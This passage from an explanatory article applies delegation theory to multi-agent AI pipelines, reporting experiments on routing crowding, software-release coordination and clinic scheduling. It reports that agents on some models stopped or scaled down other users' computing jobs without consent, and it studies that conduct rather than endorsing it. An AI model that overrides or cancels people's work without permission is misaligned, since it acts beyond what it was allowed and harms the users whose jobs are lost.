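Failure to cooperate is how far the agents fall short by their own preferences. Misalignment is the distance between each agent's preferences and its principal's, after both are put on a common scale. The scaling is needed because multiplying all of someone's scores by ten changes none of their choices. Miscalibration means that the agents give the principals the wrong relative weights. For instance, the robots might agree to hunt together but give one group a single steak and the other the rest of the mammoth.

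If all three terms are zero, the principals get the best possible outcome. Any of the three can be large while the others are small, so improving alignment alone can't guarantee a good result, though the agents may still do well by luck.

The theory is hard to apply directly. It requires knowing the preferences of every principal and agent over all possible outcomes, which nobody does for a real system. It also assumes one agent for each principal, whereas the network pipeline has four agents and one user. The point about cooperation still applies, because the two groups in the example share everything and so want the same thing. In the network pipeline, the sender could be waiting for the writer to ask security for approval while the writer assumes the sender will do it.

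In the mammoth example, a robot that hunts alone makes things worse, but agents can also fail as a group when any one of them would do better by breaking from the rest. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave groups of 50 GPT agents a routing tip and then added one sentence warning that others might follow it. The agents crowded onto one road and left the alternative almost empty, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, so the agents weren't even serving their own principals well. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction, though they did not all settle on one road. When 15 agents shared the roads with five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44.

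### Pipelines with several principals

In another of Paliskara and colleagues' tests, four users each wanted their own change in a software release, but the testing computers couldn't process all four before the deadline. When each user had a separate agent, teams achieved 81 per cent of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 78 per cent with Sonnet 5. A coordinator acting for all four users achieved 92 and 93 per cent respectively.

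Most of the difference seems to come from the order of work. In pairs of completed changes, the coordinator had done the more valuable one first at least 97 per cent of the time, and the teams at most 49 per cent. Once every agent knew the release manager's order of priority, Opus 5 teams did about as well as the best teams, which reached 97 per cent of the possible value. Sonnet 5 teams also had to be told to drop the last change to do that well. In the delegation theory's terms, the agents had lacked an agreed weighting of their principals, and someone with authority over all four users supplied it.

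The clinic instructions probably worked for a similar reason. Opus 5 agents had often booked an urgent patient on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment, and Sonnet 5 agents often suggested a waiting list or the emergency department. The new instructions told them not to offer an urgent patient any alternative to a same-day visit, which made it clear that urgent patients' needs came first.

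When agents serve several users, the question of what "the principal" would endorse has no single answer. In scenarios where researchers shared a computing budget, teams of agents running on GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-max stopped or scaled down other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 teams did so an average of 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 teams never did. Runs with this interference usually achieved more total value than runs of the same scenario without it.

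The interference often raised the group's score, but a researcher whose overnight job was cancelled by somebody else's agent would judge it differently. The scores can't settle that disagreement, because they depend on how much Paliskara and colleagues decided each job was worth. Opus 5 also spread the results more evenly among users than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models did. A builder who serves several principals therefore has to decide how much total value to give up for a fairer division, and whether any agent may cancel another user's work, before anyone can test whether the pipeline is aligned.
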